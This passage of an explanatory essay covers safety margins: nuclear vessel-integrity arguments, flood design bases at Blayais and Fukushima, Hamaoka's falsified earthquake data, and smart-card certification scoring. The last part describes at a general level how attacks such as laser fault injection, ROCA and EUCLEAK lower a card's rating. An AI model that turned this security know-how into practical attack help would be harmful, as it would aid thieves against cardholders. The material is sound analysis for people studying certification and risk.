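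Bullough and colleagues also propose scoring the whole case. Each leg gets a value called its "Worth", and a total above seven corresponds to a failure frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year. This implies that each unit of Worth represents a factor of ten, so adding the scores amounts to multiplying probabilities.

As with the two emergency pumps in the earlier event tree, this works only if the legs fail independently. Suppose three legs are worth 3, 2 and 2. If the last two rely on the same careless inspection and so share one in ten of their failures, as the pumps did, the total is about 6 instead of 7. ONR tells inspectors to judge each leg separately and then look for causes that could undermine more than one.

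### Beyond the design code

Engineering codes, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code, specify stresses, materials and standard inspections. ONR treats compliance with a code as a minimum for these vessels. Its additional requirements include independent surveillance of the manufacturer, extra checks on the steel's composition, toughness tests on the actual steels and weld metals, and repeat inspections by different teams. These requirements grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, Britain's first civil pressurised water reactor.

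An independent body also assesses the written case for the inspection method and tests the method on sample pieces. The inspectors who will use it usually have to pass blind trials, in which they look for flaws without knowing where they are. The fracture calculation is valid only if inspectors find the cracks they are supposed to be able to find.

ONR gives less weight to pressure tests and to the leak-before-break argument. A pressure test shows that the vessel was strong enough on the day, but the steel may deteriorate later, and the test itself may extend a crack. The leak-before-break argument is that a crack would grow through the wall and leak in time for the operators to shut the reactor down. ONR accepts this only as a supporting argument. Analysts cannot be sure how far such a crack would open, and inspectors may give the argument little weight for a thick wall.

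### Flaws in the steel

The operator of Sizewell A, an older gas-cooled station, had an early warning in 1996 of how much manufacturing controls could miss. Its inspectors examined selected welds in the boiler shells, which formed part of the reactors' pressure circuits. They began with the lengthwise welds, where the stress was higher and they suspected cracking, but found only minor defects. They then found extensive cracks in the welds running round the shells. Some were 25 mm deep, in plate 57 mm thick, and up to 4.4 metres long. According to ONR, the cracks had formed during heat treatment when the boilers were made in the early 1960s, so the station had run with them for thirty years. The operator cut them out and rewelded the shells.

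The Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2 started up in 1982 and 1983 with vessels made by the same process. Their safety cases depended on the forgings having no significant flaws and on factory inspections finding any that remained. In 2012, inspectors found thousands of flaws in the vessel steel at Doel 3 during its third ten-yearly inspection. They found similar flaws at Tihange 2 later that year, and both reactors stopped generating while investigators looked for the cause.

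Hydrogen caused the flaws. Steel holds less dissolved hydrogen as it cools, so the gas collects around impurities, and its pressure cracks metal that the hydrogen has also made more brittle. The ingots had contained 1.0 to 1.5 parts per million of hydrogen, and investigators could not confirm that the manufacturer had used heat treatment to remove it. The original inspections could have detected the flaws and should have reported them, and ONR notes that nobody has explained why they did not.

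Such cracks generally lie parallel to the surface of the forging, which is relatively safe because pressure inside a vessel mainly stretches the wall along its surface and does little to pull the cracks open. The Belgian regulator eventually allowed both reactors to restart. The association of western European regulators recommended that its members review manufacturing records and consider inspecting their own vessels again.

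As a large steel ingot solidifies, carbon concentrates in the part that freezes last, which the forger is supposed to cut away. At Flamanville 3 in France, the manufacturer, Areva, had assumed that its process would remove this part. But the ingots for the vessel's head and bottom dome weighed 156 tonnes, more than those for earlier reactors, and the steelmaker had changed the casting method.

In 2011 the French regulator, ASN, asked for evidence that the parts met a rule requiring adequate properties throughout their volume. Areva proposed cutting up another vessel head made the same way. In 2014, tests on that head showed about 0.30 per cent carbon near the centre, where the specification allowed 0.22. In impact tests, the samples absorbed an average of 52 joules before breaking, when the required average was 80. The worst absorbed 36, when the minimum was 60. Later analysis found a similar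 pattern of carbon in the parts meant for Flamanville. ASN accepted the bottom dome subject to further inspections, but accepted the head only until its replacement, which was then due in 2025.

None of these flaws caused a vessel to burst, and people found all of them by methods that the British approach also requires, so a defender can reasonably say that the legs of the argument worked. But the legs were less independent than the scoring assumes. In Belgium, hydrogen control and factory inspection failed on the same forgings. The Belgian vessels also shared a fault with each other, so their years of service are not quite separate evidence. In France, one manufacturing mistake also reduced the toughness on which any fracture analysis depends.

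The late discoveries support ONR's advice that some in-service inspection should be "speculative", looking for problems nobody has predicted. At Sizewell A, inspecting only the welds where engineers expected trouble would have missed the worst cracks.

### New reactors, same argument

Applicants still use TAGSI's structure. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (December 2025) is an early assessment of a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. The company bases its claim of vessel integrity on good design, materials and manufacture, testing at the start of life, analysis, and monitoring in service. It accepts that meeting the ASME code is only a starting point. It has also reduced the number of openings in the vessel and put them all above the fuel, so that a leak from one should not uncover the core.

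ONR found no fundamental shortfall, but so far it has assessed little more than a plan for the argument. The company had supplied no supporting evidence, which the rules allow at this stage, and had not yet formally classified the vessel as a component whose failure it would discount. A later applicant will have to show that manufacturers can achieve the required steel properties, and that there is enough margin between the largest tolerable crack and the smallest that inspectors can reliably find, neither of which can be taken for granted after Flamanville.

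ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a pressurised water reactor, though the inspector identified three potential shortfalls that Holtec must resolve. Holtec intends the parts that cannot be replaced to last 80 years, longer than any power reactor has yet run, so the forecast of how their steel will age has to go beyond direct experience. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* also found no fundamental shortfall at the same stage, and ONR expected to complete the next and final step in December 2026.

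### What would end the claim

The claim has held partly because steel, unlike an attacker, does not search for weak points, and it mostly deteriorates slowly enough for operators to measure. Operators also keep checking the conditions the claim depends on. But the number of vessel-years is still too small to confirm the claimed rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the claimed rate, the chance of seeing no bursts in 20,000 vessel-years would still be about 14 per cent.

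A single burst would be much more informative. At the claimed rate of 10⁻⁷ per vessel-year, the chance of even one burst in 20,000 vessel-years is about 0.2 per cent, so it would be hard to attribute the event to bad luck, although one can do so for a single 10,000-year flood. Regulators would also have to reconsider every vessel with the same steel or manufacturing history.

For an individual vessel, the claim could end much earlier. Inspectors might find a crack too close to the tolerable size, or samples might show that the steel was becoming brittle faster than predicted. The operator could then change the operating conditions, inspect more often, or pay for research to show that the margin was still adequate. If none of that is enough, ONR's guidance is that the plant has to stop operating.

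## Floods and tsunamis beyond the design basis: Blayais and Fukushima Daiichi

The designer of a plant by the sea has to estimate how high the water could rise, usually from a short record of past levels. Inspectors can test samples of a reactor vessel's steel to see how brittle it has become, but they have no such direct test for future floods. If the estimate turns out to be too low, the plant may already be decades old and hard to protect.

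### How engineers set a design flood

Engineers can start from the highest water level recorded near the site. They can fit a curve to the yearly maxima and extend it to a long return period. Or they can model the source, which for a tsunami means assuming an earthquake of a certain size on a certain fault and calculating the wave it would send ashore. Whichever method they use, they should add a margin for what it leaves out.

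If a flood level has a return period of T years, the chance that the water exceeds it at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

With T = 10,000, n = 40 gives the 0.4 per cent mentioned earlier for one plant, and n = 4,000 gives the one in three for a hundred independent plants. If the same hundred plants were protected only against a 1,000-year flood, the chance would be 98 per cent.

Flood risks at plants on the same coast are not independent, because one storm or tsunami can reach several of them. The expected number of flooded plants is still 0.4 in forty years, but the floods tend to happen together, so several plants can need outside help at once.

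The formula is easy to use, but T is hard to estimate. Suppose the 10-year flood in an estuary is estimated at 2.0 metres above normal and the 100-year flood at 2.6 metres. If every tenfold increase in return period adds the same height, the 10,000-year flood is 3.8 metres. But the true 100-year flood could be 2.9 metres, and a century of readings could easily be too short to show it. The same method would then give 4.7 metres, so an error of 30 centimetres in the 100-year flood becomes an error of 90 centimetres in the 10,000-year flood.

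A fitted curve also covers only the kinds of flood in the record. A century of readings has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a 1,000-year tsunami. If the record contains no tsunami, the curve describes only storm floods, however carefully statisticians fit it.

### Blayais, December 1999

French rules combined several of these methods. For a plant on an estuary, the design flood was the highest of three levels, which the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, lists in a review of flood protection:

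- a 1,000-year river flood at the time of the highest tides;
- a large river flood together with the collapse of the most dangerous dam upstream, at an average tide;
- a 1,000-year storm surge at the time of the highest tides.

None of the three levels includes the waves that wind raises on top of the surge. Combining a 1,000-year surge with the highest tide otherwise looks cautious, since the two will seldom coincide.

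The four-reactor Blayais plant stands on the Gironde estuary, north of Bordeaux. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm brought very strong winds at high tide. Waves washed over the dikes and flooded the basements of two fuel buildings, according to *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, a summary from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices. The water disabled pumps for emergency core cooling and containment spray at two reactors, and some of the pumps that supplied one of those reactors with cooling water from the estuary. The storm also disrupted the plant's electricity supply. The fuel was undamaged, and the event was rated 2 on the seven-level international scale.

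These pumps belonged to different systems with different jobs, but water in the basement was a common cause of failure for all of them.

The operator, EDF, recalculated the design flood for all its plants. ASNR says the new calculations included other causes of flooding, such as heavy rain, rising groundwater, reservoir failures and, on the coast, tidal waves. The French authorities also began work on a new flooding rule to replace the one that the Blayais flood had called into question.

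Other countries had little obligation to follow. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists Blayais among several warnings in the twelve years before the accident. Another was the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. The IAEA found that Japanese regulations did not take enough account of such experience and did not require operators to reassess their flood hazards periodically. Both plants had shut down safely, and a regulator in Japan could easily have seen Blayais as a problem with French dikes in a French estuary. The lesson about basements applied anywhere, but separating it from the local details took some effort.

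### Three metres, then six

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the six reactors of Fukushima Daiichi on Pacific coastal land that originally stood about 30 metres above the sea. TEPCO lowered the ground to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6. The lower site made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater to the reactors, and it put the foundations closer to bedrock.

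TEPCO based the design tsunami on the height that waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a nearby port, which the application gave as 3.122 metres. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) criticise the millimetres as false precision that would be impossible to justify even now. They also describe most of the later estimates below. The heights are above a local reference level close to mean sea level.

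| Date | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | 1960 Chilean tsunami at a nearby port |
| After 2002 | 5.7 m | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method |
| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m | Large earthquake possible anywhere along the trench |
| 2008 | 8.7–9.2 m | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Newer seabed and tide data |

TEPCO acted only on the lower figures. The civil engineers' method divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and gave each a maximum earthquake based on the historical record. The Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another, runs past Fukushima, but the method assumed that no great earthquake would happen in that stretch because none was on record. TEPCO could vary the angle and position of the earthquakes in its calculations, but doing so did not test this assumption, which was the most important one.

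In 2002, experts at the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion disagreed. They thought that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. The IAEA reports that TEPCO applied this model to Fukushima and found that the water could run up to a height of around 15 metres and flood the main buildings. This is higher than the 2008 figures in the table because a tsunami can climb well above its height at the shore as it runs inland.

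There was also historical evidence of large tsunamis. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami over the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject the claim that nobody had documented it before 2001. A 1974 catalogue gave the earthquake a magnitude of about 8.6 and the tsunami one of the highest ratings for Japan, and cited 19 earlier studies. TEPCO looked for any sand and mud the tsunami had left near Fukushima. By one account it found none, and by another it found deposits up to 4 metres above sea level but dismissed them. A Japanese seismologist pointed out after the accident that nobody could expect a record of tsunami damage at the plant itself, because a high cliff had stood there until TEPCO removed it.

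TEPCO and other utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake models, and the review was still going on in March 2011. After the 6.1-metre estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some seawater pumps, but it did nothing to protect the emergency generators from a higher flood, and the regulator did not require it to.

As late as November 2010, TEPCO told a symposium that the highest expected water level was 5.7 metres, and that it had "confirmed the safety of the nuclear plants". Synolakis and Kânoğlu found several mistakes in TEPCO's study. In it, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore and a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile produced almost the same water level, which should have made someone check the model. TEPCO also seems to have assumed that the water would rise as in a bathtub, without calculating how far it would run up the site.

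### One wave and several lines of defence

On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured a section of the Earth's crust about 500 kilometres long. The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed.

The first tsunami wave arrived about forty minutes later, and the seawalls, which TEPCO had designed for 5.5 metres, kept it out. About ten minutes after that, a second wave reached a height of 14 or 15 metres, which was 4 or 5 metres above the ground around Units 1 to 4.

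The wave disabled the power supply in several ways, which the IAEA describes in detail:

- It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, so the water-cooled generators had no cooling.
- It flooded the buildings that held the generators, many of which were in basements.
- Two air-cooled generators stayed dry, but their switchgear, which connects a generator to the equipment it supplies, was in a flooded basement.
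- At Units 1, 2 and 4 it also reached the batteries or the panels that distributed their power.

Twelve of the thirteen generators could no longer supply power. The other, an air-cooled generator on higher ground at Unit 6, still worked, and the operators eventually used it to cool both Unit 5 and Unit 6. At Units 1 and 2, the operators could not read the water level in the reactors. Staff connected car batteries to get readings from some of the instruments.

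The earthquake cut the external power lines and set off the tsunami, a common cause of failure for the generators and batteries, so the three lines of defence were not independent. With batteries, the reactors could go eight hours without mains or generator power. This second limit was based on the assumption that somebody would restore the supply by then. Restoring it took nine days at Units 1 and 2 and more than fourteen at Units 3 and 4.

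The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted, and their containments failed. TEPCO had filled the containments with nitrogen to prevent the kind of hydrogen burn that happened at Three Mile Island. The nitrogen prevented burns inside the containments, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings and exploded at Units 1, 3 and 4. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

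### Cliff edges

Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where slightly exceeding a limit causes a large loss of safety. A flood from the sea that rises 10 centimetres above the sill of a basement doorway can fill the whole basement, because the sea keeps supplying water. A flood 20 centimetres lower would do no harm inside. At Fukushima, a wave of 9 metres would still have damaged the pumps on the shore but would probably have left the generators and batteries around Units 1 to 4 dry.

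A plant's safety usually declines more gradually as shaking gets stronger than as floodwater rises. In 2007 an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on Japan's west coast, more strongly than its design allowed for. The reactors shut down safely. The earthquake broke an underground fire-fighting pipe outside Unit 1, and the water flooded part of the reactor building, but the main safety equipment survived.

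In 2011, too, the shaking at five of the six Fukushima units was significantly stronger than the original designers had estimated, but the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. A commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, thought the earthquake might have damaged some equipment before the tsunami arrived. Synolakis and Kânoğlu could not confirm this from later reports.

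Part of the explanation is that designers allow for more shaking than they expect. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite the standards' safety factor of 1.5 for ground motion, and ask why TEPCO had no similar factor for floods, which are harder to predict. Steel and concrete can also bend or crack a lot before they fail, whereas a flooded switchboard stops working at once. A factor of 1.5 applied to 6.1 metres would have given only about 9 metres, but it would have made people ask what would happen at that height.

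TEPCO had learned mainly about earthquakes from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. It built an emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi about 35 metres above the sea, on foundations that isolated it from shaking, but it did not move the generators. The centre opened in July 2010, and staff directed the response from there in 2011.

After the accident, regulators began to look for cliff edges more systematically. In the European stress tests, operators had to assume a flood or earthquake worse than the design basis and work out what would fail first and how much margin remained. *Complementary safety assessments*, by ASNR's predecessor ASN, shows that the French tests also covered storms and torrential rain that might accompany a flood.

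A stress test is useful because nobody has to agree on a return period first. If moving a switchboard upstairs lets a plant survive another two metres of water, it may be worth doing whether the flood comes once in 5,000 years or once in 50,000. But regulators still have to decide how high a flood to test, and what to do about weaknesses that are expensive to fix.

By 2014, according to the IAEA, countries were reporting new equipment to cope with long losses of power and cooling. Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had also introduced rules to stop a single cause from disabling all the safety systems at once.

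### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres hit it. Its operator, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had begun with almost the same estimate as TEPCO. In 1968 a committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people, considered the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, and put the likely maximum at about 3 metres.

The committee also considered the Jogan tsunami and another large one in 1611, although it did not know how high either had reached at the site, and chose a ground level of 14.8 metres. The company later raised its tsunami estimate to 9.1 metres and then, in 2002, to 13.6 metres, but the plant was already high enough.

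The margin was still small, because the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and left the site less than a metre above the water. The tsunami got into a reactor building's basement through a seawater channel, and four of the five external power lines failed. But some of the emergency generators survived, and the operators kept the reactors cool. If the committee had chosen 12 metres, which would have looked very generous next to an estimate of 3, the plant would probably have flooded.

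Tokai Daini, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima, kept its cooling systems running partly because its operator, unlike TEPCO, had revised its tsunami estimate and finished the work in time. The operator had raised its design tsunami from 4.9 to 5.7 metres and built a higher wall around the seawater pumps, which it finished on 9 March 2011. Two days later the water reached 5.4 metres. One of the three generators failed, but the other two powered the cooling systems.

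### Was the tsunami foreseeable?

TEPCO emphasised that the earthquake was the largest in Japan's recorded history and that several source areas had ruptured together. It argued that this was neither the earthquake that government experts had modelled nor a repeat of the Jogan earthquake. The IAEA confirms that Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of about that size had happened in similar settings in Chile, Alaska and Sumatra.

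TEPCO could be right that nobody expected a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and still have had a warning about the flood. The generators were vulnerable to any flood of that height, whatever caused it. TEPCO's trial calculation had produced about the same height from a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, which releases about one-eleventh as much energy as a magnitude 9.0.

The company did not need to believe the experts' model to act on it. The model was new and disputed, and a utility cannot rebuild a plant for every higher estimate of earthquake size. But if the company had given the model only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and a correct model meant such a flood once in 1,000 years, the combined frequency would have been 1 in 10,000 a year. That is a thousand times the frequency at which British engineers are prepared to discount the bursting of a reactor vessel.

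Sources also disagree about what TEPCO could have done. The US National Research Council thought that protecting the plant from a 10-metre tsunami might have required major changes to the harbour, and that raising the generators, batteries and switchgear would have been less disruptive but might not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think this is far too generous to TEPCO. They think that generators 6 metres above the plant's ground level would probably have survived, and estimate the cost in hundreds of thousands of dollars. They don't break the estimate down, and a dry generator is no use if its switchgear floods, as happened at Units 2 and 4. But TEPCO could have put the switchgear uphill too, and even a partial supply would have given the operators more time.

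The Diet commission put much of the blame on institutions. After 900 hours of hearings and 1,167 interviews, it concluded that the government had entrusted the regulation of nuclear power to the same bureaucracy that promoted it. Japan's guidelines for nuclear plants had not included tsunamis until 2006. Outsiders had little reason to suspect a problem, since in 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had described Japanese methods of assessing tsunami hazards as among the most advanced in the world.

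The courts have been more sympathetic to TEPCO's managers. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of professional negligence. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay damages to the company. In both cases, the judges found that the executives had lacked firm enough grounds to expect such a tsunami.

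The rulings do not settle whether the old design basis was reasonable, because a court needs stronger evidence to convict a manager than an engineer needs to move a generator. Companies that wait for evidence strong enough to convict will usually act too late.

### Hamaoka

In each of these cases, people misjudged the hazard or took too long to act on new evidence. At Hamaoka, a plant on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres from Tokyo, people manipulated the evidence itself. The operator, the Chubu Electric Power Company, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors under the rules that followed Fukushima. The rules require a "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking that the reactors must withstand. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved the company's figure in September 2023.

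Chubu had told the NRA that it calculated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. In January 2026 it admitted that its staff might have chosen the waves deliberately. An outside committee of lawyers confirmed this in September. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average. The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 ground-motion assessments under suspicion.

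An example shows why a reviewer could miss this. Suppose honest calculations give an average peak acceleration of 1,000 gal, roughly the acceleration of gravity, with a standard deviation of 150. The average of 20 random results would rarely be more than 70 gal from 1,000. But an analyst who prefers a wave of 850 can run the calculation many times and keep 19 results that average 850. The reviewer then sees 20 waves, with the chosen one in the middle. To detect the problem, the reviewer would have to ask for all the discarded runs or repeat the calculation independently.

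The committee found that the manipulation had begun by 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), an Associated Press report, says managers had harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit. The president and chairman resigned, although the committee did not directly link either of them to the manipulation. Chubu withdrew its applications but intends to submit new ones.

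Whistleblowers inside the company raised the problem in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA approved the figure and learned of the problem only seventeen months later, in February 2025, when a whistleblower contacted it directly.

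## Smart-card certification and the points system for attackers

A smart card, such as a bank card, contains a small computer that must keep its keys secret even when a thief has the card. Unlike a tsunami, a thief can choose where to attack, and with enough time and money he could extract the keys from almost any chip. Manufacturers therefore claim only that extracting them would take more effort than a stated kind of attacker can make, and the certification rules express this effort in points.

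### What a certificate claims

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects and against which threats. An accredited laboratory then tests the product, and a certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

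Certificates usually carry an Evaluation Assurance Level, such as EAL4 or EAL5, with a plus sign if the product also meets some stricter requirements. This level mostly describes how thoroughly people have documented and checked the product. The claim about attackers comes from one part of the evaluation, the vulnerability assessment, which has its own levels from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The first two cover attackers with Basic attack potential, and the next three cover Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High.

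Smart-card makers usually aim for VAN.5, and few others do. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, found that smart cards made up 52 per cent of all Common Criteria certificates since 1999 but 98 per cent of those at VAN.5.

At VAN.5, a certificate means that the evaluators found no attack scoring less than 31 points. A card can pass even if the evaluators know of attacks that score 31 or more. In this respect, the threshold is like the height of a design flood, except that the evaluators have to estimate attackers' skills and budgets.

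### Adding up the points

The European scoring rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National authorities endorsed this version in March 2025, but it would become binding only once the European Commission adopted it.

Evaluators divide an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, someone invents the attack, shows that it works, and writes a script explaining how to do it. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the script against another card of the same type. The table gives the points for identification first and exploitation second.

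| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
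| Access to samples | under 10 cards 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow existing instructions, while an expert can devise a new attack or build one from a research paper. The manufacturer shares "restricted" information under a non-disclosure agreement, and only particular teams have access to "sensitive" information. The number of samples matters because an attack may destroy several cards before it works. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is generally standard, and anything over €200,000 is bespoke.

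Open samples are special versions of the product on which evaluators can run their own test software. Evaluators may also get samples whose secret keys they know. Both save months of work, but a real attacker may be unable to get them. The evaluators therefore calculate the score twice, once for an attacker without the samples and once for the work they did, with points added for obtaining the samples. They normally use the lower result.

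The sum of both phases gives the card's resistance to that attack:

- 0–15 points: no rating
- 16–20: Basic
- 21–24: Enhanced-Basic
- 25–30: Moderate
- 31 or more: High

A card's result depends on the lowest-scoring attack against it. For attacks near the limit, Slegers gives 11 to 20 points for exploitation and at least 13 for identification. If the lowest-scoring attack on a card scores 24, the manufacturer has to raise that score by seven points, to 31, perhaps by making the attack require confidential information or many more cards.

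An attack also counts as High if any factor is "not practical". For a run of 20,000 cards, that includes any attack that needs more than 1,025 cards to develop or more than 248 to repeat. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit for time, but the limit depends on how people use the card. An attack that takes a week is useless if the bank cancels a lost card's key within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be worth doing if every card contains the same key.

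### A laser attack, factor by factor

ENISA gives a worked example in which the attacker exposes the chip and fires a laser at it, causing an error that makes it skip a security check. The hypothetical chip has no protection against light.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month, 3 | under a week, 4 |
| Expertise | proficient, 2 | proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | public, 0 | public, 0 |
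| Access to samples | under 10 cards, 0 | under 10 cards, 0 |
| Equipment | specialised, 3 | specialised, 4 |
| Open samples | not needed, 0 | – |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The chip scores 18, which is Basic and 13 points short of the highest level. ENISA then scores the same chip in packages that are harder to open. Sandwiching it between circuit boards adds 3 points, for a total of 21. Gluing it to another chip that it needs to work adds 6, for a total of 24. Neither package gets the chip to Moderate, so the manufacturer would have to change the chip itself.

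### How the total falls

A card's score can fall without any change to the card. Suppose inventing an attack takes an expert (5 points) more than a month (5), with some restricted documents (2), about 20 cards (1) and a machine that costs €220,000 (5). Repeating it takes a proficient attacker (2) just under a month (6) with a similar machine (6). The card scores 18 points for the first stage and 14 for the second, and passes with a total of 32.

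Then a refurbished version of the machine goes on sale for €190,000. ENISA counts refurbished prices, so the machine now qualifies as specialised equipment and scores two points fewer in each phase. The total falls to 28, which is too low for VAN.5.

Next, somebody publishes the method with detailed instructions. A proficient attacker can now adapt it to this card in less than a week, so the first 10 points become 4 and the total falls to 22. An AI assistant that let a proficient attacker do an expert's work could have a similar effect. If the restricted documents also appear online, the total falls to 20, which earns only a Basic rating.

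Publication mainly affects the identification score, because the rules already assume that whoever invents an attack gives others the script for it. ENISA calls this assumption the worst case and notes that rival criminals may not want to share.

Until the authorities decide that a new kind of attack is "mature", evaluators give it points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. After that, they count only the work of applying it to a particular card. The timing matters to manufacturers because the same attack can score less the following year.

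### Who revises the list

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its rules, describes how industry and government agencies share the work. The International Security Certification Initiative, an industry body, and the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) both contribute to the rules. A certification body decides when an attack is mature, and JHAS makes sure that different countries use the same date. In the European scheme, national authorities now do this coordination.

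Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies also compile a list of attacks. It includes physical tampering, faults, side channels (information that leaks through a chip's physical behaviour), weak random-number generators and attacks by one program on another. Evaluators must consider every attack on the list and should look for new ones, but they don't have to carry them all out. ENISA publishes only outlines and refers readers to the certification bodies for details. This avoids giving attackers instructions, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the list is up to date.

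Manufacturers have useful information for this work, since they know the market for expensive chip-analysis tools and control most of the second-hand trade. They also have an interest in the result, because a lower equipment rating can make their products fail certification.

A certificate covers a particular version of a product and reflects the attacks known when the laboratory tested it. Under the EU scheme, it normally lasts no more than five years. The certification body can review it earlier, for example after a new attack, and then confirm, withdraw or replace it. Manufacturers can get "maintenance" for small changes to a product without a complete new evaluation.

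Reviews are more complicated when a card has several layers. The chip, its cryptographic library and the operating system may each have a separate certificate, and the passport or payment software on top relies on all three. Reusing these certificates avoids repeating tests, but evidence about the bottom layer may be years old by the time somebody certifies the top one. Slegers marks a year and a half against each layer.

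Withdrawing a certificate does not remove the cards from people's pockets. The issuer still has to update or replace them.

### ROCA: weak keys from a certified library

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can calculate the private key. In 2017 researchers discovered that a software library from Infineon, a German chip maker, had been choosing primes with a special structure that made them much easier to find. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the computing time needed to break a key would cost $40 to $80 to rent for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

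The attacker needed only the public key and never had to touch the card. Nemec and colleagues had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys when they announced the flaw, and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Products with the flaw had been getting Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out*, a 2017 blog post from the security company RSA, notes that the chip and its firmware had reached EAL5+.

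By a rough, unofficial count, the library would have failed on the points scale if an evaluator had found the attack. Developing the attack would score 11 to 15 points, mostly for time and expertise. Repeating it on a 1,024-bit key would add 7 to 10, since a hundred processors could do the work in about a day. The total of 18 to 25 is well below the 31 needed to pass.

The test list seems to have been more at fault. Evaluators check random-number generators, but the ROCA flaw was in how the library turned a generator's output into keys, so a card could pass every generator test and still produce weak keys. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw from the statistics of many keys they had exported from cards, without taking a chip apart or reading its code, and a laboratory could have done the same.

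The scope of certification may also have contributed, because the Common Criteria leave national schemes to assess the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms. RSA itself was sound, but Infineon's way of choosing primes was partly mathematics and partly programming, so each group of reviewers could easily have assumed that the other would check it.

The method also spread quickly. Nemec and colleagues announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 but withheld the details of the attack for two weeks. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) used the case to study how fast someone could develop an attack from such a limited disclosure. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had also shown that the attack could take less time than its discoverers had first thought.

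### EUCLEAK: a leak that evaluators missed for 14 years

Nemec and colleagues suggested elliptic-curve cryptography as one alternative for owners of affected chips. Infineon's elliptic-curve library had a different flaw, which nobody reported for another seven years.

The flaw affected ECDSA, a method of signing messages that uses a new secret number for each signature. Anyone who learns one of these numbers can calculate the private key from the corresponding signature. In *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), the attacker holds an electromagnetic probe near the chip and measures how long the chip takes for each step of a calculation on the secret number. The library disguised the number by multiplying it by a random 32-bit value, but there are only about 4 billion such values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

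Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. The attack took a few minutes of measurements with the device open, then about a day of calculation, which he thought he could reduce to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

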